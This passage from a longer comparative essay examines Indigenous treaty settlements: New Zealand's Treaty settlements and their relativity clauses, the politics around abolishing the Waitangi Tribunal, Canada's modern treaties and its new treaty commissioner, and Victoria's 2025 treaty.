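A bill to abolish the Tribunal could depend on Opportunity, a centrist party led by Qiulae Wong that entered Parliament for the first time at this election. If Opportunity voted against the bill, the vote would be tied at 65 to 65, and a tied vote fails in New Zealand's Parliament. If it abstained, the governing parties would pass the bill by 65 to 58.

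It is not clear how hard Wong would fight over this. *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* (Chapman, 2026) calls leaving the Tribunal alone one of Opportunity's bottom lines. But the demands Wong set out on 10 November concerned competition, lobbying and political donations, health, climate and fishing, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon meets Opportunity’s Qiulae Wong ahead of possible pact*. Te Ao Māori News also says that Treaty policy was not among the party's five bottom lines. The published list is the better evidence, so Opportunity could trade the Tribunal away. The party did campaign on restoring Treaty clauses that the government had removed (Tukaki, 2026, *Resetting the Relationship*), and it has said that the Treaty would guide its negotiations.

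By 1 December the parties had not agreed on anything, including the Tribunal. Luxon and Wong had met once since the final count, and Luxon's office called the meeting "constructive" (The Straits Times, *New Zealand PM Luxon holds ‘constructive’ coalition talks with Opportunity’s Wong*). New Zealand First had earlier ruled out working with Opportunity, and Wong has refused to support a government with Peters as foreign minister. Until the parties reach a deal, Luxon's ministers stay on as a caretaker government, which cannot make significant decisions on its own except in an emergency. Parliament has to meet by 14 January if there are no recounts (*Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election*, 2026), but the talks could continue after that.

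The Iwi Chairs Forum, which represents 94 tribal organizations, has urged Labour to form an alternative government, a 70-seat coalition with the Greens, Te Pāti Māori and New Zealand First (The Straits Times' *New Zealand centre-left parties urged to assess alternative path to power*). New Zealand First governed with Labour from 2017 to 2020, but both parties ruled out a repeat before the election, and Hipkins has said that Labour's position has not changed. New Zealand First has the quickest plan to abolish the Tribunal, but the tribal leaders presumably thought the other three parties, which oppose the plan, could hold it back.

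## New Zealand's settlements: final terms with an adjustment formula

A Waitangi Tribunal finding often starts negotiations over a historical claim, but compensation usually comes from a settlement with the Crown. The Crown insists that each settlement be full and final, so the group cannot raise the same claims again. Two of the largest early settlements, with Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu, also have a relativity clause, which gives the group further payments when total settlements with all groups pass a set sum. Each group accepted NZ$170 million in the 1990s, and by December 2025 the clauses had brought the two another $806 million combined.

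### From claim to Act

The group first chooses negotiators, and the Crown decides whether to recognize their mandate, meaning their authority to speak for everyone the claim covers. This gives the Crown some say over who represents the other side. The two sides sign terms of negotiation, usually reach an agreement in principle, and then initial a detailed deed. Adult members of the group vote on the deed. If enough approve, both sides sign it, and the government introduces a bill to give it legal effect.

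Ngāti Hāua, a tribe (*iwi*) in the central North Island, negotiated with the Crown for nine years, according to Inside Government's *Crown and Ngāti Hāua end negotiations* (2026). It initialled its deed of settlement in November 2024 and signed it in March 2025, according to the *Treaty Settlements Quarterly Report, 1 July 2024* (2025) from Te Tari Whakatau, the government's settlements office. Parliament passed the settlement Act in January 2026. The tribe received $19 million and 64 culturally significant sites, and the Act pardoned two men whom the Crown had tried under martial law in 1846.

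Waikato-Tainui reached the first major settlement in 1995. By the tribe's account, the Crown had confiscated more than 1.2 million acres from it after the invasion of 1863. In the New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement* (1995), the Crown apologized for the invasion and promised redress worth $170 million. This sum included the value of the land the Crown returned. The Crown also paid interest of almost 8.9% a year on whatever it had not yet handed over, so it had little to gain from delay.

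By 2018 Parliament had enacted about 70 settlements, worth roughly $2.2 billion in total. It passed at least six more settlement Acts between January 2025 and May 2026, according to Te Tari Whakatau's reports, including its *Treaty Settlements Quarterly Report, 1 July 2025* (2026).

These sums are small compared with the losses. Waikato-Tainui estimated in 1995 that the confiscated land, after 130 years of development, was worth at least $12 billion, which would make its $170 million settlement about 1.4% of the loss. Commentators often put settlements as a whole at 1% to 2% of losses, but there is no agreed valuation of everything Māori lost. Goldsmith, who is also the minister for Treaty negotiations, concedes that no settlement can fully compensate for the Crown's injustices (Inside Government's *Crown and Whakatōhea iwi settle three decades of negotiations*).

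### The final settlements of the 1940s

Both tribes had already accepted settlements that the Crown called final. Ngāi Tahu's grievance was that the Crown had bought most of the South Island without providing the reserves it had promised. In 1944 Parliament awarded the tribe £300,000, paid at £10,000 a year for 30 years. In 1946 it gave Waikato about £6,000 a year for the confiscations. By 1995 that annuity was still only $15,000 to $17,000.

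Inflation was one reason the settlements didn't last, as with the Robinson annuities. The settlements also rested on narrow inquiries. A royal commission in the 1920s had called the Waikato confiscations "excessive", but its terms of reference prevented it from considering whether they breached the Treaty. The sum for Ngāi Tahu was based on an inquiry into only one of the Crown's purchases, and the Tribunal later found that the tribe had not properly agreed to the 1944 terms.

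These weaknesses gave the tribes good arguments, but nobody had the power to act on them until Parliament let the Tribunal hear historical claims in 1985. Ngāi Tahu filed a claim in 1986 and Waikato-Tainui in 1987. Waikato-Tainui won a court case over Crown coal land in 1989, and direct negotiations began that year. Parliament used ordinary statutes both to make the earlier settlements final and to reopen them.

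The modern settlements have stronger foundations. The Crown admits specific breaches, the group votes on the terms, and the Act removes the Tribunal's power to hear the settled claims. In its deed, Waikato-Tainui acknowledged that the settlement was "fair, final and durable", and the Crown acknowledged in return that the tribe was forgoing a substantial part of what it had sought. Waikato-Tainui would therefore find it hard to argue that it had not understood how little it was getting. But a future Parliament could restore the Tribunal's power by a simple majority.

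The Crown wants finality to budget for settlements and assure voters that it will not pay twice for the same wrong. Landowners benefit too, because a settlement usually removes the Tribunal notices from their land titles. Many tribes want finality because negotiations take decades and run up large legal bills, and elders die waiting. A tribe that settles can invest the money. Finality also protects the tribe from a later government that might think the settlement too generous. The New Zealand Government's *Maniapoto Deed of Settlement General Matters* (2021), a deed with another tribe, still aims at "a final and durable settlement", in return for $165 million.

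### Why the first tribes wanted a relativity clause

In December 1994 Jim Bolger's National government announced that it would spend no more than $1 billion on all historical claims, a limit that became known as the fiscal envelope. Māori gatherings around the country rejected it. The Waikato-Tainui deed records that the tribe never agreed to the limit either.

The limit made settling early a difficult choice. If Waikato-Tainui accepted 17% of the supposed total and the Crown later abandoned the limit, tribes that had held out could do better. The Crown could not convincingly promise to keep to $1 billion. The relativity clause solved this by making the Crown pay Waikato-Tainui more if it broke the limit, which also removed one reason to wait.

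According to Te Tai's *Chapter 1*, an online history of the settlement, the two sides agreed to the clause late at night and at the last minute. The deed shows signs of haste. One sentence required the tribe's trustee to send itself any objection to the Crown's calculations. The parties gave themselves ten working days to check the text. Te Tari Whakatau's *Waikato-Tainui Raupatu* shows that they had amended the deed four times by the end of 1997.

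Only Ngāi Tahu obtained a clause like Waikato-Tainui's, partly because its leader, Tipene O'Regan, kept in touch with Waikato-Tainui's negotiator, Robert Mahuta. The government then realized what the clauses might cost and stopped offering them. Bolger has defended the decision by saying that somebody had to go first.

### How the formula works

Waikato-Tainui's 17% is its $170 million divided by the $1 billion limit. Once the total passes that limit, the tribe can claim enough to bring its own redress back up to 17% of the total. In 1994 dollars, the payment is

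17% × total redress − $170 million − earlier relativity payments

If the total reaches $1.5 billion, the tribe is due $85 million, which is 17% of the $500 million above the limit.

Ngāi Tahu also received $170 million, but its percentage is lower because the Crown provided the money later. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement Section 18* (1997) adjusts the sum for inflation since 1994, which reduces it to about $161 million, or 16.1% of $1 billion.

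| Total redress, 1994 dollars | Due to Waikato-Tainui | Due to Ngāi Tahu |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $1.5 billion | $85 million | $80.5 million |
| $2.0 billion | $170 million | $161 million |
| $2.5 billion | $255 million | $241.5 million |

The total in the table is adjusted only for inflation. The deeds use a stricter measure to test whether the total has passed $1 billion, one that also discounts later settlements by a real after-tax interest rate. The worked example in the Ngāi Tahu deed starts with a rate of about 3.7% a year. At that rate, $100 million of redress in 2012, in 1994 dollars, would count as only about $52 million towards the $1 billion. Once the discounted total passes $1 billion, the payment formula counts the full $100 million.

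The stricter test therefore delayed the tribes' first payment, and they received no interest for the delay, but it did not reduce their share of the excess. In the deed's example, the inflation-adjusted total is already $1,069 million when the discounted total reaches $1,007 million.

### What the Crown has paid

A settlement with the Tūhoe tribe took total treaty payments past $1 billion in September 2012 (Gower, *Treaty payments total more than $1 billion*, 2012). Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu can claim every five years, so their next payments are due in 2027. The amounts below come from Te Tari Whakatau's *Waikato-Tainui* (2025) and *Ngāi Tahu* (2025).

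| Relativity payments | Waikato-Tainui | Ngāi Tahu |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | $70 million | $68.5 million |
| December 2017 | $190 million | $180 million |
| December 2022 | $101.5 million | $96.5 million |
| After disputes, 2014–2025 | $38.2 million | $61.4 million |
| Total | $399.7 million | $406.4 million |

At 2% inflation, Waikato-Tainui's payments are worth about $250 million in 1994 dollars. This implies total Crown redress of roughly $2.5 billion, also in 1994 dollars, which is two and a half times the original limit. The headline figure for 2018 was lower, but it is older and may not include the same things.

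The payments have not always been popular, but The Spinoff's *Why Ngāi Tahu and Tainui’s Treaty payment top-ups are fair and legal* is right to defend them. The Crown had agreed to the formula in a signed deed, and the payments were large because it had spent far more on other tribes than it had said it would. According to the article, the wording of Stuff's report on the $370 million paid in December 2017 implied that the money was excessive and that the Crown had paid it furtively.

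The clauses disadvantage tribes that settle later by giving the Crown a reason to keep their settlements small. Above the limit, every $100 million of redress for another tribe costs the Crown about $33 million more in payments to the two tribes that have the clauses. The largest tribe, Ngāpuhi, has yet to settle its historical claims.

### Disputes over what counts

The formula is precise, but the parties still had to agree on which spending to count. The Ngāi Tahu deed provides for arbitration only if both sides agree to it at the time; otherwise, either side can go to court. In 2013 the Crown and both tribes agreed to independent arbitration, according to Scoop's *Ngāi Tahu & Waikato-Tainui payments*.

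By December 2025 the arbitrator had held six hearings and ruled for each side on some points. The hearings are confidential, so taxpayers and other tribes cannot check the reasoning. The deeds also left open whether the Crown owes interest on a disputed sum paid late. Ngāi Tahu sued over this in the High Court and settled for $3.75 million in 2024.

About 10% of Waikato-Tainui's relativity money and 15% of Ngāi Tahu's came only after a dispute. A tribe without good lawyers and accountants might not have received that money. The rest came in the regular payments, under governments led by each of the two main parties. This is a much better record than that of the Augmentation Clause in the Robinson Treaties, which required the Crown only to consider paying more than $4. The New Zealand clauses require the Crown to calculate the total every year, show the tribe its figures and pay a definite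 amount by a deadline.

### What the clauses leave out

The clauses protect each tribe's share of the total but not the value of its settlement. If the Crown had kept the total to $1 billion, neither tribe would have received anything more, whatever happened to land prices or to its own population. The formula also counts only redress for historical claims. Waikato-Tainui's right to claim ends in 2045 and Ngāi Tahu's in 2044, so the Crown could avoid further payments by settling the remaining claims after those dates.

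Both deeds exclude redress that does not normally have a commercial value, such as a role in managing public land or a right of first refusal when the Crown sells property. So if the Crown gave a later tribe more control over a river and less money, the two early tribes would receive less. Both deeds also exclude the relativity payments, because otherwise each tribe's payment would increase the other's. Ngāi Tahu's deed also excludes spending on "good government", which includes programmes open to all Māori on a fair basis.

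### Promises that depend on later law

In 1995 the Crown could only promise to propose the settlement Act, because ministers cannot bind Parliament. The Waikato-Tainui deed allowed either side to withdraw if the Act had not passed by the end of the year. The Act became law in November and gave the tribe a right of first refusal over certain Crown land. The Act then governed that right instead of the deed, so Parliament could change the right without amending the deed. The New Zealand Parliament's *Waikato Raupatu Claims Settlement Act 1995* (1995) also modified the public works law for land the tribe received.

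Other promises rely on general statutes. Waikato-Tainui kept its claim to the Waikato River out of the 1995 settlement. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement in Relation to the Waikato River* (2009) provided for joint management agreements, which work alongside planning law. In August 2023 Parliament passed a replacement for much of that law, with provisions meant to preserve settlement arrangements. A new Parliament repealed the replacement in December. Each time, tribes had to persuade ministers and officials to preserve terms they had already negotiated.

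A new law can also reduce the value of a settlement that it doesn't mention. In 2008 Parliament created an emissions trading scheme that made it expensive to convert older plantation forests to other uses. Ngāi Tahu had taken forest land as part of its settlement and complained that the scheme cut its value. In 2009 the government agreed to let Ngāi Tahu and four other tribes plant trees on conservation land and earn carbon credits. Ngāi Tahu obtained this remedy by bargaining when the government needed Māori Party votes for changes to the scheme.

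If Parliament weakens such a promise, as the bills of September 2026 would weaken Treaty clauses in other Acts, a tribe can negotiate, protest or complain to the Tribunal about a new breach. Parliament could also cancel the relativity clauses, but it would have to do so openly, by taking away a sum that the Crown itself had calculated.

Officials can also neglect a settlement without any change in the law. In 2024 the government reported for the first time on how 26 agencies were carrying out their settlement commitments. Of the 14,594 commitments with a recorded status, 77% were complete or on track and 18% had not yet come into effect, according to Potaka's *Greater Reporting On Treaty Settlement Commitments*. The agencies had trouble delivering the other 5%, according to Te Ao Māori News' *New report reveals more than 2500 Treaty settlements not yet triggered* (2024). That is about 730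 commitments, and the true number may be higher because the agencies assessed themselves.

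## Canada's modern treaties: scheduled review and outside oversight

New Zealand's settlements are meant to close historical claims for good. Canada's first modern treaties had the same aim, but its negotiators have since moved towards agreements that the parties expect to revisit. A modern treaty is a comprehensive land claim agreement made since 1975, usually in a region where the Crown had never obtained the land by treaty. Canada has about 26 of them, covering roughly 45% of its land and sea, according to the Fort Frances Times' *Bill C-10 will hold government's feet to the fire on implementation*. They contain more than 8,000 obligations across about 30 federal departments.

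The federal government began negotiating these treaties after a lawsuit by the Nisga'a of the Nass Valley in northwestern British Columbia. The Nisga'a narrowly lost the case, *Calder v. British Columbia*, in 1973, but six of the seven Supreme Court judges accepted that Indigenous peoples had held title to their land when colonists arrived. Those six split evenly on whether the Nisga'a still held theirs. After the ruling, governments could no longer assume that unceded land was free of Indigenous claims.

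### What a modern treaty contains

The Nisga'a treaty came into force on 11 May 2000, after 27 years of negotiation. It gave the Nisga'a ownership of about 2,000 square kilometres of the Nass Valley, including the minerals, and about $190 million in instalments. They also have a share of the salmon catch and seats on committees that help manage fish and wildlife. The Nisga'a government can pass laws on matters such as land use, language and education. In return, the Nisga'a gave up ownership of more than 90% of their traditional territory.

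The Nunavut agreement of 1993 gave the Inuit of the eastern Arctic about 350,000 square kilometres of land and more than $1.1 billion. It led to a new territory, Nunavut, rather than a separate Inuit government. Inuit are about 85% of the territory's population. Boards with Inuit and government nominees review proposed mines, license water use and set hunting limits, though a minister often makes the final decision.

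These terms outrank ordinary statutes because section 35 of the constitution protects treaty rights, and a 1983 amendment confirmed that these include rights under land claims agreements. Parliament passes a statute to bring each treaty into force, but repealing that statute would not by itself end the treaty rights. A clause in the Nisga'a treaty also gives it priority over any conflicting federal or provincial law.

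The constitutional protection normally does not extend to funding agreements and implementation plans, because the parties keep them in separate documents outside the treaty. These documents expire after a fixed term, so the promises that come up for revision most often have the weakest legal protection.

### From surrender to renewal

In 1971 Quebec announced a vast hydroelectric project on rivers flowing into James Bay, without consulting the Cree who hunted there. The Cree and the Inuit to their north sued, and in November 1973 a judge ordered work to stop. An appeal court suspended his order a week later. The two peoples negotiated under great pressure to settle because construction continued.

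In the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement of November 1975, the Cree and Inuit of northern Quebec agreed to "cede, release, surrender and convey" all their rights in about a million square kilometres of land. In return, they received $225 million, ownership or control of about 14,000 square kilometres (a little over 1% of the area), and exclusive hunting and fishing rights over about 150,000 more. The agreement also created an income programme for people who lived by hunting and trapping.

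Parliament's statute approving the agreement went further than the text the Cree and Inuit had signed. It extinguished all Indigenous people's rights in the territory, including those of neighbouring peoples who had not taken part in the talks.

Governments wanted Indigenous peoples to surrender their original rights so that investors and officials would know exactly which rights remained. Many Indigenous negotiators objected to providing that certainty by declaring that these rights no longer existed. Under the Nisga'a treaty, Nisga'a Aboriginal rights instead "are modified, and continue as modified", in the form the treaty sets out. But the treaty is also, by its own terms, a full and final settlement, and the Nisga'a release to Canada any right they turn out to have that differs from those in the treaty.

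Critics concluded that modification amounted to surrender. They have a good case on land, since the Nisga'a cannot claim the other 90% of their territory, just as the Cree cannot reclaim theirs. But the change does affect where the remaining rights come from. Under the James Bay wording, the Cree exchanged their old rights for new ones granted by agreement, while the Nisga'a still hold rights that are older than Canada. A court interpreting an unclear term could take that into account.

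In September 2019 Canada, British Columbia and the First Nations Summit, which represents nations negotiating treaties in the province, endorsed a policy that rejects extinguishing Indigenous rights. It starts from recognition of those rights, does not require a full and final settlement, and expects the parties to renew a treaty periodically. The policy guides negotiators but does not bind Parliament, so a nation benefits only if the new approach is written into its own treaty.

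### What happens at a scheduled review

Some treaties already included scheduled reviews before 2019. The parties to the Tla'amin treaty, which took effect in 2016 on the coast northwest of Vancouver, review it every 15 years. Before each review, any party can notify the others of matters it wants to discuss, such as whether Tla'amin laws fit well with federal and provincial ones. The parties must then meet and answer each other in writing.

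No party has to accept an amendment. If one refuses, the others cannot take the refusal to arbitration or to court, and the existing terms continue.

This default protects a nation from losing rights at a review, which matters when the other side is much stronger. But it also lets a government that is content with the existing terms attend the meetings, write its answers and concede nothing. The duty is firmer than the one in the Robinson Treaties because the review has a set date, so officials cannot neglect it for a century. However, nobody outside the negotiations can order a better result. The first Tla'amin review is not due until 2031.

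Parties can also amend a treaty without a scheduled review. Cree Grand Chief Paul John Murdoch told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Indigenous and Northern Affairs in March 2026 that the parties had amended the James Bay agreement 30 times by its fiftieth anniversary (*Evidence*, 2026). That is an average of one amendment every 20 months to an agreement that its drafters had presented as permanent.

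### The British Columbia treaty process

Most of British Columbia had no treaties when the province joined Canada, and successive provincial governments refused to negotiate any until 1990. In 1992 Canada, the province and the First Nations Summit agreed to set up the British Columbia Treaty Commission, which opened the next year. Negotiations go through six stages:

1. The First Nation files a statement of intent, describing its territory and the people it represents.
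2. All three parties show that they are ready, with negotiators, mandates and money.
3. They sign a framework agreement listing the subjects to negotiate.
4. They negotiate an agreement in principle, which sets out the main terms.
5. They complete the treaty, and each party ratifies it.
6. They put it into effect.

For ratification, the First Nation's members vote first. The provincial legislature and then Parliament have to pass statutes approving the treaty.

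The Commission has five members. The First Nations Summit chooses two, each government chooses one, and the three parties choose the chief commissioner together. The Commission decides when a nation is ready to negotiate, distributes funding, helps with deadlocks and reports publicly on progress. It cannot set terms or compel anyone to sign.

For many years First Nations borrowed most of the money they needed to negotiate and were expected to repay it from their eventual settlements. A nation that had borrowed heavily could not easily walk away from a poor offer, and every extra year of talks reduced what it would finally receive. The federal government replaced the loans with grants in 2018. In its 2019 budget it set aside $1.4 billion to cancel old debts from treaty negotiations across Canada and reimburse nations that had already repaid theirs.

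In more than 30 years, the process has brought three treaties into force, with the Tsawwassen First Nation in 2009, the five Maa-nulth nations in 2011 and Tla'amin in 2016. The Nisga'a negotiated their treaty separately. All the parties ratified a treaty with the Yale First Nation, but the nation decided in 2016 not to put it into effect. Members of the Lheidli T'enneh voted down their treaty in 2007 and 2018.

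Members of the K'ómoks First Nation on Vancouver Island approved a treaty in 2025, and British Columbia's legislature passed it in 2026. Interior News' *K'ómoks Treaty Receives Royal Assent in the BC Legislature* reports that federal ratification was the next step, after which the parties would set its effective date. K'ómoks would then be the province's ninth modern treaty nation.

Because of the slow pace, no treaty negotiated under the 2019 policy has been in force long enough to reach a renewal date. The evidence on how revision works in practice therefore comes from older agreements.

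### The Cree lawsuits and the Paix des Braves

Murdoch told the committee that when he began working on Cree affairs, the Cree had 25 lawsuits under way and "every single chapter" of the James Bay agreement was in litigation. Many of the disputes concerned promises to support community and economic development, which the agreement described only in general terms. The Cree also fought logging on their hunting grounds.

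Quebec had a reason to negotiate because it wanted to build more dams. In the early 1990s the Cree had campaigned in the north-eastern United States against a project on the Great Whale River, urging buyers of Quebec's electricity to use other suppliers. New York's power authority cancelled a large contract in 1992, and Quebec shelved the project in 1994. Although the Cree could not easily force Quebec to carry out the 1975 agreement, they had shown that they could make its next project very expensive.

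In February 2002 Quebec and the Cree signed the Paix des Braves (Peace of the Braves), a 50-year agreement that about 70% of Cree voters had approved. The Cree dropped their lawsuits against Quebec, consented to a project that diverted most of the Rupert River, and took over Quebec's development obligations under the 1975 agreement. Quebec changed its forestry rules and gave the Cree a role in applying them.

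Quebec agreed to pay the Cree $23 million in the first year, $46 million in the second and at least $70 million in each of the remaining 48 years. That comes to at least $3.43 billion over 50 years. The payments rise above $70 million under a formula based on the value of hydroelectricity, forestry and mining in the territory.

Like the Augmentation Clause in the Robinson Treaties, the formula ties payments to what the land produces, but it requires Quebec to make a definite calculation every year. The guaranteed minimum also protects the Cree if industry declines.

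The Cree made a similar agreement with the federal government in 2008. Murdoch said that the talks made significant headway under a Liberal prime minister and that a Conservative government then signed the agreement. He credited leaders and long-serving civil servants on both sides with keeping the talks going.

| Agreement | Term | Money | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bay agreement, 1975 (Cree and Inuit) | Permanent | $225 million, over about 20 years | $11 million |
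| Paix des Braves, 2002 (Cree and Quebec) | 50 years | At least $3.43 billion | $69 million |
| New relationship agreement, 2008 (Cree and Canada) | 20 years | $1.4 billion | $70 million |

Prices more than tripled between 1975 and 2002, and the later payments cover services that the two governments would otherwise have owed, so the Cree gained less than the table suggests. Still, the two later agreements turned vague duties into sums that anyone can check, and both have end dates. The Cree and Canada will have to agree by 2028 on what follows the federal agreement, without the 25 lawsuits that helped produce it.

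### Nunavut's lawsuit over implementation

The Nunavut agreement had a kind of scheduled revision. The parties signed a separate implementation contract that set funding for the first ten years, after which they were to negotiate new amounts. The contract ran out in 2003, and they could not agree on the next one.

Nunavut Tunngavik, which represents Inuit under the agreement, also complained that Inuit held only about half of government jobs, although Article 23 set the goal of employing them in proportion to their share of the population. It also complained that the federal government had failed to set up a system for monitoring the Arctic environment and society. The agreement allowed arbitration only if both sides consented, and Nunavut Tunngavik said that Canada had refused all 17 of its requests.

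In December 2006, Nunavut Tunngavik Incorporated sued Canada for $1 billion. In 2012 a judge awarded it $14.8 million for Canada's failure to set up the monitoring system. The Court of Appeal set the award aside in 2014 and sent the question of damages to trial. Canada settled in May 2015 for $255.5 million, most of which went to training Inuit for employment. The parties also agreed on a new dispute procedure intended to make arbitration easier to obtain.

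Nunavut Tunngavik recovered about a quarter of what it had claimed. The new dispute procedure may matter as much as the money, because the original arbitration clause was almost useless while Canada could refuse to arbitrate. Although the treaty had constitutional status, a review date and an arbitration clause, the Inuit needed a billion-dollar lawsuit to get the money and the new procedure.

### Renewing the money for self-government

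An Indigenous government needs a regular income to run schools, courts or health services, and it usually receives much of this through a funding agreement with Canada that lasts about five years. The treaty or self-government agreement requires the parties to negotiate a replacement but doesn't set the amount. If the talks run late, the old agreement usually continues for a time. This prevents a sudden loss of services, though the nation may have to rely on outdated funding levels.

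The Teslin Tlingit Council in Yukon, whose agreement took effect in 1995, went to court over how Canada calculated its funding. For years Canada had based the amount largely on the number of people registered under the Indian Act, the federal statute that defines who counts as a "status Indian", even though the council's government also served citizens who were not registered.

Suppose a nation has 1,000 citizens, of whom 750 are registered, and needs $10,000 per citizen each year to provide services. A formula that counts only registered people gives it $7.5 million a year when it needs $10 million. Over a five-year agreement, the shortfall is $12.5 million.

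In 2019 the Supreme Court of Yukon ruled that Canada had to negotiate funding on the basis of all the council's citizens. The judge did not set a figure, so the council still had to negotiate one. The same year Canada adopted a new funding policy, written with self-governing nations and meant to base payments on what an Indigenous government's responsibilities cost. Repeated negotiation at least gives a nation several chances to correct a bad formula, whereas the payment to the Anishinaabe stayed at the same amount from 1875.

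The council had already sued the Crown in 2015, because Parliament had changed Yukon's environmental assessment law without the council's agreement. Parliament repealed the disputed changes in 2017. Duane Gastant' Aucoin, a member of the council's executive, told the committee that his people did not care which party governed, because their treaty was with the Crown.

### Why treaty nations asked for a commissioner

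In each of these episodes, an Indigenous people had to find the breach, prove it and pay its own lawyers. In Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Huu-ay-aht leads push for modern day treaty commissioner* (2026), John Jack, chief councillor of the Huu-ay-aht First Nations, one of the Maa-nulth nations, complained that going to court was the only recourse and that it took money and time and eroded trust between the parties.

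In February 2026, Nisga'a president Eva Clayton told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Indigenous and Northern Affairs that her nation had spent two-thirds of its treaty's first 25 years in dispute resolution or litigation. One dispute is with the federal fisheries department, over agreements that the Nisga'a believe threaten their treaty fishing rights. Clayton said the Nisga'a had to ask for arbitration even though other federal departments supported them. *Treaty Nations seek relief from costly disputes as watchdog Bill C-10* (2026) points out that the money spent on such disputes could have gone to services for the nation's citizens.

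The Nisga'a and other treaty peoples formed the Land Claims Agreements Coalition in 2003 and began asking for an independent body to monitor Canada's performance. A Senate committee supported the idea in 2008, and the coalition presented a formal proposal in 2017. The Auditor General, who checks federal spending and programmes for Parliament, could examine treaty implementation but had published only three reviews devoted to it.

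In 2023 the government promised to develop options for an oversight body jointly with treaty nations. The minister later thanked the Tłı̨chǫ, the Tla'amin and the Cree, among others, for their help (openparliament.ca, 2025). The first result, Bill C-77 of October 2024, died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Bill C-10, introduced on 25 September 2025, was identical to C-77, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada.

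Parliament of Canada's *An Act respecting the Commissioner for Modern Treaty Implementation* (2025) records the progress of Bill C-10. A House committee held four hearings on the bill and made no amendments. The House passed it on 21 September 2026, and it went to a Senate committee on 6 October. It became law on 19 November, as Nunatsiaq News' *Bill C-10 becomes law, creates modern treaty watchdog* (2026) reported the next day. The first reports of its passage explained how the government would choose a commissioner but did not name one.

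### What the commissioner can and cannot do

*Bill C-77* (House of Commons of Canada, 2024), whose text the government reused for C-10, lets the commissioner review or audit any federal activity related to carrying out a modern treaty. A minister or an Indigenous treaty partner can refer a matter, but the commissioner decides which matters to take up. The commissioner can also start an inquiry without a complaint, whereas the Waitangi Tribunal has to wait for a claim.

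The commissioner has the right to access federal records. A department that receives draft findings must answer them in writing, and the treaty partner concerned may also do so. The commissioner then sends a final report, with both sets of answers, to the Speakers of the two houses of Parliament, who must present it within 15 sitting days. In the report, the commissioner can also criticize an Act of Parliament as inconsistent with a treaty's aims.

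The appointment rules give the office some independence. The minister must consult treaty partners and the leaders of parliamentary parties, and both houses must approve the choice. The term is up to seven years, and a commissioner can serve a second term (Bulowski, 2026, *Canada to have independent modern treaty commissioner*). The government cannot dismiss a commissioner early without cause and a request from both houses.

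But the commissioner can only make recommendations. A department that ignores a report pays no fine and doesn't have to change its conduct. The commissioner cannot award compensation, decide a legal dispute or order a government to negotiate, and under the bill an audit does not replace a treaty's own dispute process. If a department withholds information, the commissioner and the minister have to discuss the problem and work out a protocol. Provincial governments are outside the mandate, although they are parties to the treaties in Quebec and British Columbia.

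The budget is also small. The government set aside $10.6 million over four years, or about $100,000 a year for each of the 26 treaties. An office with that budget can examine only a few of the 8,000 obligations at a time.

The Conservatives opposed the bill. According to openparliament.ca's *Commissioner for Modern Treaty Implementation Act*, they mainly argued that the office would duplicate the Auditor General's work and that ministers should answer for the treaties directly in Parliament. Garnett Genuis, a Conservative member, added in the House that the commissioner would lack the power to solve the problems. Jamie Schmale, who spoke for the party on the committee, agreed that governments of both parties had neglected the treaties but predicted that the reports would get a week of attention and then be forgotten.

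David Wright, a law professor who once audited federal departments, replied to Schmale that serious findings do lead to changes. He gave the example of an audit he had worked on, which examined the boards that regulate offshore oil on Canada's east coast. The example favours his case, because the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico had recently made offshore safety urgent. His stronger point was that a specialist office can return to the same department every few years, which the Auditor General has rarely done on treaties.

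Aucoin compared the commissioner to the "shame totems" that the Tlingit used to carve for people who had broken their word. They cut the pole down once the person had put things right. He did not expect shame to work every time, but said a critical report would strengthen the council's case if it had to sue again.

This may turn out to be the office's main value. In the earlier example with sides A and B, a penalty has to be at least 80 to make B keep its promise when complaints succeed half the time. If public audits raised the success rate to 80%, a penalty of 50 would be enough. The commissioner cannot impose the penalty but could make it more likely that a court or an arbitrator will. But under one provision, nobody can call the commissioner as a witness, so a nation would have to rely on the published report.

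Schmale is right that the law has no consequences for a department that does nothing. But his argument supports adding consequences, such as a deadline for acting on recommendations or automatic arbitration after a critical finding, more than it supports having no commissioner. Ministers have been answerable to Parliament since the first modern treaty, and that did not prevent the disputes in Quebec, Nunavut and Yukon. Wright also told the committee that amending the bill at that stage would have meant unilaterally changing a text that the treaty nations had helped write.

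Like the Waitangi Tribunal, the office depends on an ordinary statute that a later Parliament could repeal. The minister must consult treaty partners before proposing a change to the law but does not need their consent. An independent reviewer must examine the law within five years and every seven years after that, and a parliamentary committee must do so at least every ten years.

The new office's mandate covers only treaties that came into force after 1974. Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, which belongs to Treaty 8 of 1899, told the committee that he did not object to the exclusion of older treaties. He feared that Canada might extend the model to them and have an official measure them against federal policy rather than what his ancestors had understood. He wanted Canada to carry out the existing treaty and saw no need for a new agreement.

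## Victoria's treaty of 2025 and the plan to repeal it

In November 2025 the government of Victoria, a state in south-eastern Australia, signed a treaty with Aboriginal representatives. The treaty transferred no land, but it came with a permanent elected body that would negotiate further treaties. Canada's modern treaties, by contrast, usually settle land and money first and leave the parties to revise the arrangements later. A year after the signing, the Liberal and National parties, which campaign together as the Coalition, won Victoria's state election after promising to repeal the legislation behind the treaty.

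Victoria's 2025 treaty was the first between an Australian government and Indigenous peoples, according to NITV's *Treaty in Victoria explained* (2026). The British had claimed Australia as land belonging to nobody, so they made no treaties there. Victorian documents use "First Peoples" for the traditional owners of land in the state and other Indigenous Australians who live there. First Peoples make up about 1% of Victoria's population.

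### Nine years of preparation

In February 2016 the state government met Aboriginal representatives to discuss self-determination and a plan to recognize Indigenous people in the national constitution. The representatives said they wanted a treaty (Hobbs and Larkin 2022).

They did not want to negotiate it at once, because they had no body that could speak for all of them to a much more powerful government. Hamilton and Hobbs (2025), in *Treaty-Making in Australia and Considerations for Canada*, describe how they built one first. A 2018 Act required the government to recognize a representative body that Aboriginal people had designed, and the First Peoples' Assembly of Victoria held its first election in 2019. The assembly and the government then spent almost five years preparing for the talks:

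- They set up the Treaty Authority as an independent umpire to oversee negotiations and help resolve disputes.
- They created the Self-Determination Fund, which the government does not control, so that Aboriginal groups could pay for their own negotiators. First Nations in British Columbia had to borrow for this.
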